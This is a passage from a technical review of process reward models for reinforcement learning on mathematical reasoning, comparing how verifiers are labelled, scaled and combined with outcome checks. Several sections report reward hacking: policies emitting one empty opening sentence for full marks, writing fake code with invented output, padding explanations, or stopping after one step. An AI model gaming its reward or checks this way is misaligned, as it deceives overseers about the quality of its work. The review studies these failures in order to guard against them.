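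The best results came from combining the two automatic methods. In consensus filtering, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge and the completions agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a verifier trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger filtered data set, a 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5. The judge, a larger model that had helped to label the verifier's training data, scored only 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly. The verifier probably did better because the two labelling methods make different mistakes, which the filter removes.

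However, this recipe may not suit progress rewards. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, and a hard label records only whether any completion succeeded. A verifier trained on hard labels does not predict the chance of success, so the difference between two of its scores does not measure progress. Zhang and colleagues tested how well filtering helps a verifier find errors, which is a different task from estimating small changes in the chance of success.

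### Labels from outcomes and from inside the model

*SPRM* (2026) is closer to the idea of progress because it estimates each step's marginal contribution, using answers labelled only with their final outcomes. The method borrows from cooperative game theory, in which players share a payoff according to what each one adds.

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its step labels from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model's router assigns a probability to each sub-network, and a step scores high if the selected sub-networks get a large and steady share of the probability. A separate verifier then learns to predict these scores from the text. When Deng and colleagues used this verifier to choose which step a model should redo, average accuracy was 1.4–1.7 points higher than with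 the better of two other automatic verifiers.

These labels require almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the routing. But they measure something like the model's confidence. Deng and colleagues also rescale the scores within each answer, so even a perfect solution contains steps that score low compared with the rest. The rescaled scores work for choosing a step to redo, but a reward has to be comparable between answers.

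### Verifiers that reason before they score

The verifiers above read a step and output a number. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes generative verifiers, which first write a critique of the step and then use it to score the step. *ScalePRM* trains both types, one that gives only a verdict on each step and one that writes its reasons before each verdict.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a generative verifier that needs as few as 8,000 step labels and beats conventional verifiers trained on far more. That number is a little misleading because, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out, ThinkPRM and a similar verifier, GenPRM, learn from critiques written by reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters. Researchers then filter these critiques using human labels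 or sampled completions. ThinkPRM with 14 billion parameters scores 59.1 on ProcessBench, and GenPRM with 32 billion scores 77.6.

TIPS, a method from Fan, Cong and colleagues, needs no step labels for training. A model reads a finished solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards only that prediction. The step labels still improve, because checking the steps is a good way to judge the answer. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2.

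The written reasoning was essential. With a related 4-billion-parameter model, TIPS raised the score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned first, but by only 0.7 when it gave labels alone. Fan, Cong and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is how much the written reasoning $Z$ reveals about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model had already extracted from the solution, $R$. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the model's initial uncertainty about the outcome $D$, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate, $P_e$. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. If both outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit), the model ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the steps fully determine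 the outcome (0 bits), the reasoning must provide at least 0.53 bits of information about the step labels. The bound weakens when wrong steps often lead to right answers. It also doesn't guarantee that the labels the model finally writes are correct.

When Fan, Cong and colleagues applied TIPS to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its predictions of the final outcome kept improving, but its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, peaked early and then fell. They suspect that the model had found a shortcut for spotting wrong answers without checking each step. If they are right, a verifier can hack its own training reward before anyone uses it to train a policy.

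Getting better at finding errors also did little to help the model choose answers. When the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model had to pick the best of eight solutions, its average accuracy rose only from 72.8% before TIPS to 73.3% after.

### Checking proofs

Verifying a proof is harder because there is often no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to find the problems in a proof and uses its judgements to train another model to write better proofs. A verifier can correctly reject a bad proof while reporting a fault that does not exist, so DeepSeek adds a second check, meta-verification, to assess whether the reported problems are real. This greatly reduced the number of invented faults. As the proofs became harder to check, DeepSeek used more computation to verify them and turned the results into new training labels, without human annotators.

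Formal proof tools such as Lean can check steps without relying on a language model's judgement. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so its verdicts have no sampling error. Verifiers of ordinary mathematical prose can learn from these verdicts, as *LeanPRM*'s does, but a person or model must first translate the prose into Lean, and if a step is mistranslated, the verdict applies to a different claim. Lean also checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful, so a progress reward would still need an estimate of how much closer the step brings the proof to completion.

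### Asking a general decision model

The newest approach does not train the verifier on steps. It uses a decision model, which answers a multiple-choice question by giving each option a probability, in a single pass and without writing any text. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) asked a 26-billion-parameter decision model built by their company, FuturixAI, whether each step was correct. It scored 77.0 on ProcessBench without any step labels, while Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 72.2 in the same test.

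The decision model is almost four times as large, so the comparison does not show that step training is unnecessary. A fairer comparison is with the decision model's underlying language model, which scored 68.2 when Agnihotri and Kapoor read its next-token probabilities instead. This suggests the general training in decision-making helped.

They also checked the decision model's verdicts with sampled completions. They took 800 failed answers by a small model and had the small model restart from just before and just after the step flagged as the first error. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. With a randomly chosen step, the success rate was the same before and after. The flagged steps therefore had an average progress of about −0.06 for that model, so judging correctness did identify steps that lowered the chance of success.

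In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask a decision model directly whether each step an agent took made progress towards the task. Their method, DM-PRM, gives the model the record of the agent's actions, including whether the agent succeeded in the end. The method improved agents on two benchmarks, and scoring 128 attempts takes about ten seconds and costs about $0.12. Developers have to write a question for each new environment, and the decision model used in the paper is closed, so nobody outside the company that provides it can examine its training data.

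DM-PRM returns the decision model's confidence that a step helped, not the change in any prover's chance of success, so a trivial step and a decisive one could both score 0.95. Filler, which earns nothing when progress is measured exactly, earns nothing under DM-PRM only if the decision model recognises it.

### Four ways to scale a verifier

The table gives average ProcessBench scores. The sizes are in billions of parameters, and the prompted models had no special training as verifiers.

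| Verifier | Source of step labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd labels, 7B | Completions | 28.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Completions | 40.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Judge | 46.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | People | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | People and a stronger model | 59.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Completions and judge, filtered | 73.5 |
| FuturixAI's decision model, 26B | None | 77.0 |
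| GenPRM, 32B | Completions and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72B | Completions and judge, filtered | 78.3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | None (final outcomes only) | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

"Scaling" a verifier may mean using more labels, using a larger model, using more computation for each verdict, or retraining it repeatedly. The evidence for these approaches differs a great deal.

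More labels help. When Fan, Cong and colleagues retrained two older methods that learn from outcomes on 197,000 solutions instead of 3,200, AutoPSV's score rose from 28.6 to 45.3 and ImplicitPRM's from 26.7 to 41.5. But the quality of the labels often matters more than their number, as the results for human labels and consensus filtering show. *SCAN* (2025) aims to reduce both the noise in completion-based labels and the computation needed to produce them. In Fan, Cong and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.7 with SCAN and 77.7 with TIPS.

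Enlarging the verifier brings a smaller gain. Zhang and colleagues' score rose by only 4.8 points when they increased the verifier's size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues likewise found that using a stronger model to produce the labels helped more than using a larger verifier.

The best evidence is that verifiers improve when they use more computation on each verdict. Without any TIPS training, the model in the labels-only experiment scored 47.5 when it gave labels alone and 63.8 when it reasoned first. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, still has the highest score in the table. The drawback is the extra computation, since reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every answer. After training, verdicts with reasoning averaged 1,829 tokens, compared with 48 for labels alone.

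Repeated retraining of the verifier has the least direct evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 alternates between improving its verifier and its proof writer, and PRIME, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, updates its verifier on the policy's own answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 combined retraining with extra computation for checking proofs, so we cannot tell from its success how much the retraining contributed. ProcessBench cannot isolate that contribution either, because its solutions are fixed and no model was trained to write them for a verifier's approval. A verifier could score 85 on it and still badly misjudge the text a policy produces after thousands of updates against that verifier.

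## What models learn when a process verifier is the reward

The argument for progress rewards depends on a verifier staying accurate while a model trains against it. ProcessBench cannot test this, but several groups have tested it more directly by training a policy on a verifier's scores and separately measuring how often the policy succeeds.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

A test set measures a verifier's average accuracy on a fixed collection of solutions, but reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. Training makes high-scoring text more common, including text that scores high only because of the verifier's errors. Wang and colleagues add that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the verifier's training data, where the verifier's scores are least reliable.

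Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the verifier overrates. These answers score 0.9 and the rest average 0.4. On a test set of the policy's early answers, this mistake lowers the verifier's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But in the idealised update that Setlur and colleagues analyse, with a learning rate of 1, each round multiplies the odds of such an answer by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. After 14 rounds these answers make up more than half of the policy's output, and after 20 rounds about 96%.

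Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect by adding deliberate errors to an exact checker for arithmetic answers. When the checker also accepted answers that were nearly right, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write fake code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less damage, because the policy could put it in front of sound reasoning. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome followed.

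Wrongly rejecting correct answers was less harmful, because the policy learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected and then caught up. A single accuracy figure does not separate the two kinds of error, and process verifiers often make the more dangerous one, accepting incorrect steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 69.3% on PRMBench, a test of step verifiers, and a new training method only reduced it to 47.1%.

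A verifier can become more accurate and easier to hack at the same time. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare final answers with stored ones, which raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But a policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached an average accuracy of 55.6% at its best, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the original model and 55.0% for one trained with hand-written matching rules alone. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easily fooled by empty characters or garbled text, while those that gave only a verdict were more robust. The reasoning verifiers that do well on ProcessBench may have the same weakness, although Huang and colleagues tested answer verifiers rather than step verifiers.

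*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* provides the closest comparison for step verifiers. Its two verifiers used the same base model and the same solutions, but one learned from human step labels and the other from a language model's own token probabilities. They were equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. As rewards, they behaved very differently:

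- With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on the supervised verifier collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Training on the unsupervised one ran for all 532 iterations with no sign of hacking.
- With Qwen2.5-7B, the supervised verifier led to empty or nearly empty answers from about iteration 30, which it scored at about 0.65. The unsupervised verifier led to hacking from about iteration 100, when the policy began to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it set out the two cases and went no further, for a score of 0.99.

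The researchers then trained a third verifier by the supervised method, using labels from the unsupervised verifier. The policy no longer gave empty answers but learned to write its whole solution as one long step. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method.

### Overoptimisation and verifier size

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models that score whole answers by predicting which of two a person would prefer. Collecting human ratings throughout training was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then trained a policy against a small model and used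 the gold model to measure the policy's true quality.

The true reward first rose and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted it against a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, they found

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The true reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and its value there is $\beta d$. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. The peak is very sensitive to $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha/\beta$ rises from 3 to 4 because $\beta$ falls by a quarter, the policy can move 2.7 times as far before its true reward declines, and the best true reward roughly doubles.

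More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, since the true reward at a given distance from that point stayed the same. This result may depend on the training settings, but it suggests that such penalties limit hacking mainly by limiting how far the policy moves.

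Later work gives a less hopeful picture of what more data can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At each size, the achievable gain in true reward was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. To double the divergence that the data can support, a developer has to square the number of comparisons. Increasing the data from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. The experiments used selection among samples and a direct reweighting of the policy, so the law may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

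A better verifier can still make a large difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, three frontier models rechecked the criteria that this training verifier had newly marked as met. The table shows how many of those criteria all three models judged unmet.

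| Training verifier | Agreement with frontier models before training, medical | Newly credited criteria rejected, medical | Newly credited criteria rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Test accuracy identified the safer verifier here, where the gap was wide. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy. A verifier's size alone did not reliably indicate its quality. A 30-billion-parameter candidate agreed with the frontier models on only 62% of medical criteria, compared with 90% for a 20-billion-parameter candidate.

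### *Reward Under Attack*

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a process verifier's scores as its only reward. The training problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

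They did this with two public verifiers. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the verifier from Zhang and colleagues that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, looks for the first error, and the reward was its lowest step score.

With Skywork as the verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems the AIME sets each year. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

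With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors. Once every answer in a group is this sentence, the rewards are all equal and give GRPO no signal for changing the policy.

#### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the Skywork policy had learned to reason better or to write in a style that the verifier scored highly. They took its answers to the 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and had the answers reworded without changing the mathematics.

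| Answers to AIME 2025 problems | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the answers removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style and the remaining 57% to content. But accuracy on the training problems had barely improved, so the verifier was probably overrating the mathematics as well as the wording. The 43% is a rough estimate because it comes from a single training run, and the paper gives no score for reworded answers from the untrained policy, which would show how much rewording lowers scores in general.

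#### Which errors the verifiers missed

The researchers also altered solutions from ProcessBench and recorded how the scores from the 7-billion-parameter versions of both verifiers changed. A good verifier should give the same score when only the wording changes and a lower score when the change makes the solution wrong.

| Change | Qwen: mean change in score | Skywork: mean change in score |
|---|---|---|
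| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Skywork failed to detect most of the added assumptions. Qwen detected many of them but gave others almost the maximum score. Some of Skywork's failures may be justified, however. For example, one altered solution to a remainder problem only adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20. A model finishing that solution could ignore the assumption and still get the right answer, so a verifier that estimates the chance of success should not lower the score much.

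The paper's results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. According to its text, Skywork's score typically falls by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changes, but the averages in its summary table show a larger fall for Qwen. The result for missing questions is easier to interpret. Qwen scores a solution almost as highly without the question, so it is mainly checking whether the steps fit together and cannot assess whether they lead towards the answer.

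Rewording ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02, but rewording the trained policy's answers lowered it by 0.17. The two tests used Skywork verifiers of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who saw only the result on ordinary solutions would have concluded that the verifier ignored style. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. These strings worked well against the small Skywork verifier but poorly against the two larger verifiers.

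### Would progress rewards have prevented this?

Neither run used progress as the reward. Rewarding the change in Skywork's score, instead of the score itself, would not have helped if training added up the changes over each answer. The sum is the final score minus the starting score, and the starting score is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The policy would have received the same training signal and learned the same elaborate, wrong solutions.

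Crediting each step with only its own progress, as in PAV training, would remove the reward for filler that leaves the score unchanged. But a step that wrongly raises the score would still be rewarded for the increase, so this method would not prevent undeserved gains like the Skywork policy's, whose reward rose by about 0.7 with almost no gain in accuracy.

The Qwen policy's empty sentence is a better case for progress rewards, because an accurate progress reward would give it nothing. But subtracting one Qwen score from the next would not measure progress, because the verifier scores whether each step is correct. Two correct steps in a row both score close to 1, so the second would earn about zero whether it is decisive or empty. The developer would have to train the verifier to predict the chance of success, then reward the change in that prediction from one step to the next.

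The policy's tendency to stop needs a separate remedy. If training ends the answer after the empty sentence without counting it as a failure, the policy receives a total reward of zero. A full but wrong attempt receives a negative total, because the prover's chance of success falls from its starting value to zero. The policy would then get more reward for giving up than for trying and failing. Setting the value of an unanswered problem to zero, or adding a reward for the correct answer, removes this advantage.

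The problems were also far too hard for the policy, which makes these runs an extreme test. A model that solves about one AIME problem in 30 has a near-zero chance of success from almost every prefix, so its true progress is tiny and even a modest verifier error will outweigh it. An outcome reward would not have helped much at first, because nearly every answer would have received zero. Progress rewards should help most on hard problems, but a verifier's mistakes also matter most there. Setlur and colleagues' PAV kept improving its policy for 10,000 iterations under easier conditions, with an outcome reward and problems that the policy could often solve.

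### Anticipating and limiting the damage

A test can give more warning if it includes the kinds of text that a policy is likely to learn. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes such an audit. Before training, the researchers wrote faithful, incomplete, padded and wrong explanations of access decisions, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. They also checked whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average.

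One verifier checked only that the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision, so it could not penalise irrelevant ones. In an audit, it preferred the worse explanation in 21% of pairs, and its scores were too high on average. The audit results predicted that the policy would learn to pad its explanations, and it did. In one example from late in training, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's final score was 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

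The audit predicted the kind of failure but not how much damage it did across different models and training set-ups. The designers can also only write test cases for weaknesses they have thought of. Padding is an obvious one, but few people would have thought to test a mathematics verifier on a single cheerful sentence.

During training, the verifier's own scores don't reveal reward hacking. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The verifier had learned from 10,000 attempts to predict the chance of success. After 400 training steps, the model's success rate started to drop, falling from 82% to 70%, while the verifier's average score kept rising. Choudhury also trained several verifiers on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree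 when the model began to exploit one of them, but all their scores rose together.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a more useful signal in the policy itself. They had it write answers while it could see the grading criteria, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. Over each training run, this measure correlated at 0.91–0.97 with the frontier models' scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The method needs written grading criteria, which mathematics problems usually lack.

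Retraining the verifier deals with the changing policy more directly. In each of three rounds, Choudhury collected 10,000 attempts from the latest policy, trained a new verifier on them, and trained the policy against that verifier while keeping the policy close to its previous version. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. It still levelled off within each round, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the current verifier.

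Choudhury also tried a reward close to Setlur and colleagues' formula, giving equal weight to the policy's own chance of success and to progress under a second, moderately good policy. When the reward used the chance of success alone, one run's success rate fell from about 64% to 32% before recovering. With progress added, the success rate rose steadily for 700 steps and reached 82%. But the progress estimates came from 70,000 attempts and the other estimates from 10,000, so the extra data may explain much of the improvement. Separately, Choudhury trained one verifier to predict the chance of success and another to rank actions from the same position, which is closer to measuring progress. The policies trained on them did about equally well, although the ranking verifier had less data to learn from.

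## Combining process rewards with checked outcomes

Choudhury's retraining corrected some of a verifier's errors. Developers can also limit the harm from errors that remain by using a check on the final answer to restrict what the verifier can reinforce. PURE took a step in this direction by using checked answers on a tenth of its problems, as did PAV by including an outcome term in its effective reward, but both only add process and outcome rewards. Newer methods control how the two interact. They all rely on the outcome check being sound, which is a safer assumption for stored numerical answers than for test suites.

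### Why adding the rewards is not enough

Most of these methods build on GRPO, which gives each answer in a group the following advantage, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a problem and only answer A is right. Answer A's reasoning is sound but clumsy, so the verifier gives its steps an average score of 0.4. Answer B is fluent but wrong, and its steps average 0.9. The table shows the advantages under three rules, and the last rule is explained below.

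| Answer | Passes the check? | Average step score | Outcome only | Outcome plus step score | Step scores centred on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.4 | +1.73 | +1.44 | +2.13 |
| B | No | 0.9 | −0.58 | +0.33 | −0.21 |
| C | No | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.61 |
| D | No | 0.2 | −0.58 | −1.22 | −0.91 |

*All scores are invented for illustration.*

If the step score and outcome reward are simply added, B's advantage is positive, so training makes B more likely even though it failed the outcome check. If the step score counted double, B would get the same reward as the right answer.

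### Using the verifier only when every answer fails

The strictest remedy is to use the verifier only when the answers in a group all pass or all fail the outcome check. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group from outcome rewards alone. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers will all pass or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

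Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a process verifier only when every answer in the group fails. If $p_{i,k}$ is the verifier's score for step $k$ of answer $i$, which has $H_i$ steps, the advantage of step $j$ is

$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} & \text{if some answers pass and some fail} \\[2ex] \dfrac{c_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)} & \text{if every answer fails} \end{cases} \qquad\text{where } c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{H_i} p_{i,k}$$

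In the example above, this gives the same advantages as the outcome alone, so B's high score has no effect.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on MATH, using the Qwen verifier that gave full marks to an empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy (%) |
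|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Outcome only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6 |
| Product of the step scores | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, only when every answer fails | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate matters more than how the method credits steps. Rewarding the product of the step scores on every problem ruined the model, but with the gate, the same reward did about as well as the better outcome-only method. Agrawal and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one, but these figures average the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and over two-thirds of the 3.0-point gain comes from one benchmark, AMC.

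The verifier's errors have their full effect when the gate is open, which is most of the time on hard problems. After one epoch of GRPO, both models still failed every attempt on about 40% of MATH problems and about 78% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. Agrawal and colleagues found that the verifier's scores were also less reliable on the harder collections.

They prove that the advantages stay the same if a change in style shifts or rescales $c_{i,j}$ equally across the whole group. This result does not cover padding in only one answer. Suppose two failed answers contain the same three steps, each with a score of 0.8, and the second answer begins with three filler steps that also score 0.8. Before division by the standard deviation, the filler steps get advantages of +2.4, +1.6 and +0.8, while the real steps get 0, −0.8 and −1.6 in both answers. Because $c$ is a raw sum of step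 scores, a policy can still gain from filler when every answer fails. The training runs capped answers at 512 tokens for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger one, which left little room for padding.

The researchers also tested for hacking on problems that the small model still failed after an epoch of GRPO. A policy rewarded with the product of the step scores averaged 0.51 under the Qwen verifier but only 0.03 under a second verifier, trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. With VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that its policy relied less on the quirks of one verifier. However, the higher average under the second verifier did not come with more correct answers, as the two policies were right on 1.7% and 1.6% of answers.

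### Comparing answers with the same outcome

A verifier can also influence every group without favouring wrong answers over right ones. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the process score $S_i$ of each right answer but subtract the average score of the group's wrong answers, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$, from each wrong one:

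$$A_i = A^{\text{outcome}}_i + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer passes} \\ S_i - \mu_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Their method, PROGRS, gives the last column of the first table when $\lambda = 1$. Answer B is still the best of the wrong answers, but its advantage is now negative. The protection depends on the weight, because B would become more likely again if $\lambda$ were above about 1.6.

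In a real example, the model had to find the maximum of $(wx+xy+yz)/(w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2)$ for positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. The argument was well organised and received a process score of 0.736. The group's wrong answers had an average score of 0.643, so centring, which subtracts this average, reduced the bonus to 0.093.

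PROGRS subtracts $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ only from wrong answers, which penalises being wrong and has about the same effect as increasing the outcome reward by $\lambda\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that this centring reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, as a baseline does, but that would be true only if they subtracted $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ from every answer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the outcome more weight. This explanation fits one of their comparisons, which used four answers per problem. Subtracting the whole group's average from every process score gave an average accuracy of 29.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for PROGRS.

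With eight answers per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS averaged 35.6%. PROGRS without centring reached 32.2%, and DAPO, an outcome-only method, reached 31.5% with 16 answers per problem. PROGRS did not keep its lead with a 7-billion-parameter policy, averaging 42.1% compared with 42.6% for one of the outcome-only runs.

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, groups in which every answer is right. These groups become common as a policy improves, and outcome rewards then stop providing a training signal, which the paper calls signal exhaustion. In an outcome-only run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

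PAPO adds a second advantage that compares right answers only with one another:

$$A_i = A^{\text{outcome}}_i + \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{right}}(S)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{right}}(S)} & \text{if the answer passes and at least one other does} \\[1.5ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score $S_i$ comes from a language model that reads the whole solution alongside a reference solution. The model gives 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor faults and 1 for sound reasoning. Unlike a progress reward, PAPO can therefore discourage lucky guesses. A high score for a wrong answer has no effect because PAPO never uses it.

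Using the judge's scores as the only reward led to severe reward hacking. Accuracy reached 44.0% by step 300, and then the answers grew much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward rose to its maximum. PAPO reached 51.3% accuracy with the same judge.

Tan and colleagues also tried multiplying the outcome reward by the judge's score, which gives every wrong answer zero. This reached only 46.7%. Multiplication and PAPO give identical advantages in groups where every answer is right, so the difference must come from groups with both right and wrong answers, although Tan and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to the all-right groups. In mixed groups, PAPO compares the right answers on a separate scale, so the gap between right and wrong does not obscure the differences in quality.

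Two controls suggest that the judge's scores were informative. When Tan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, the policy did worse than with outcome rewards alone. When they rewarded longer correct answers instead, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. The judge also agreed with the majority of three human graders on 94.6% of 332 correct answers from the untrained model. The researchers did not repeat this check on the trained policy's answers, which averaged about 4,600 tokens by the end of training.

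### Building the outcome into the step score

Gating and centring both leave the verifier's scores as they are. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, instead train the verifier so that its step scores combine into a prediction of the outcome. For each step $h$, their verifier predicts $e_h$, the probability that the step makes a right answer impossible, given that no earlier step has done so. The predicted chance that the solution is still on track after step $h$ is

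$$S_h = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_h)$$

The reward for the step is the change in the logarithm of this chance:

$$r_h = \log S_h - \log S_{h-1} = \log(1 - e_h)$$

If three steps have a 10%, 50% and 0% chance of being the fatal one, their rewards are −0.11, −0.69 and 0. The total is $\log 0.45$, where 0.45 is the predicted chance that the finished answer is right.

The reward is never positive, so filler receives at most zero, as it does under Gao and colleagues' Clip. Because $S_h$ cannot rise, the policy also gets no credit for recovering from a mistake, unlike with the progress rewards in PAV. This is consistent in principle, since a mistake that the policy can repair is by definition not fatal, but in practice the verifier has to predict which mistakes the policy will repair.

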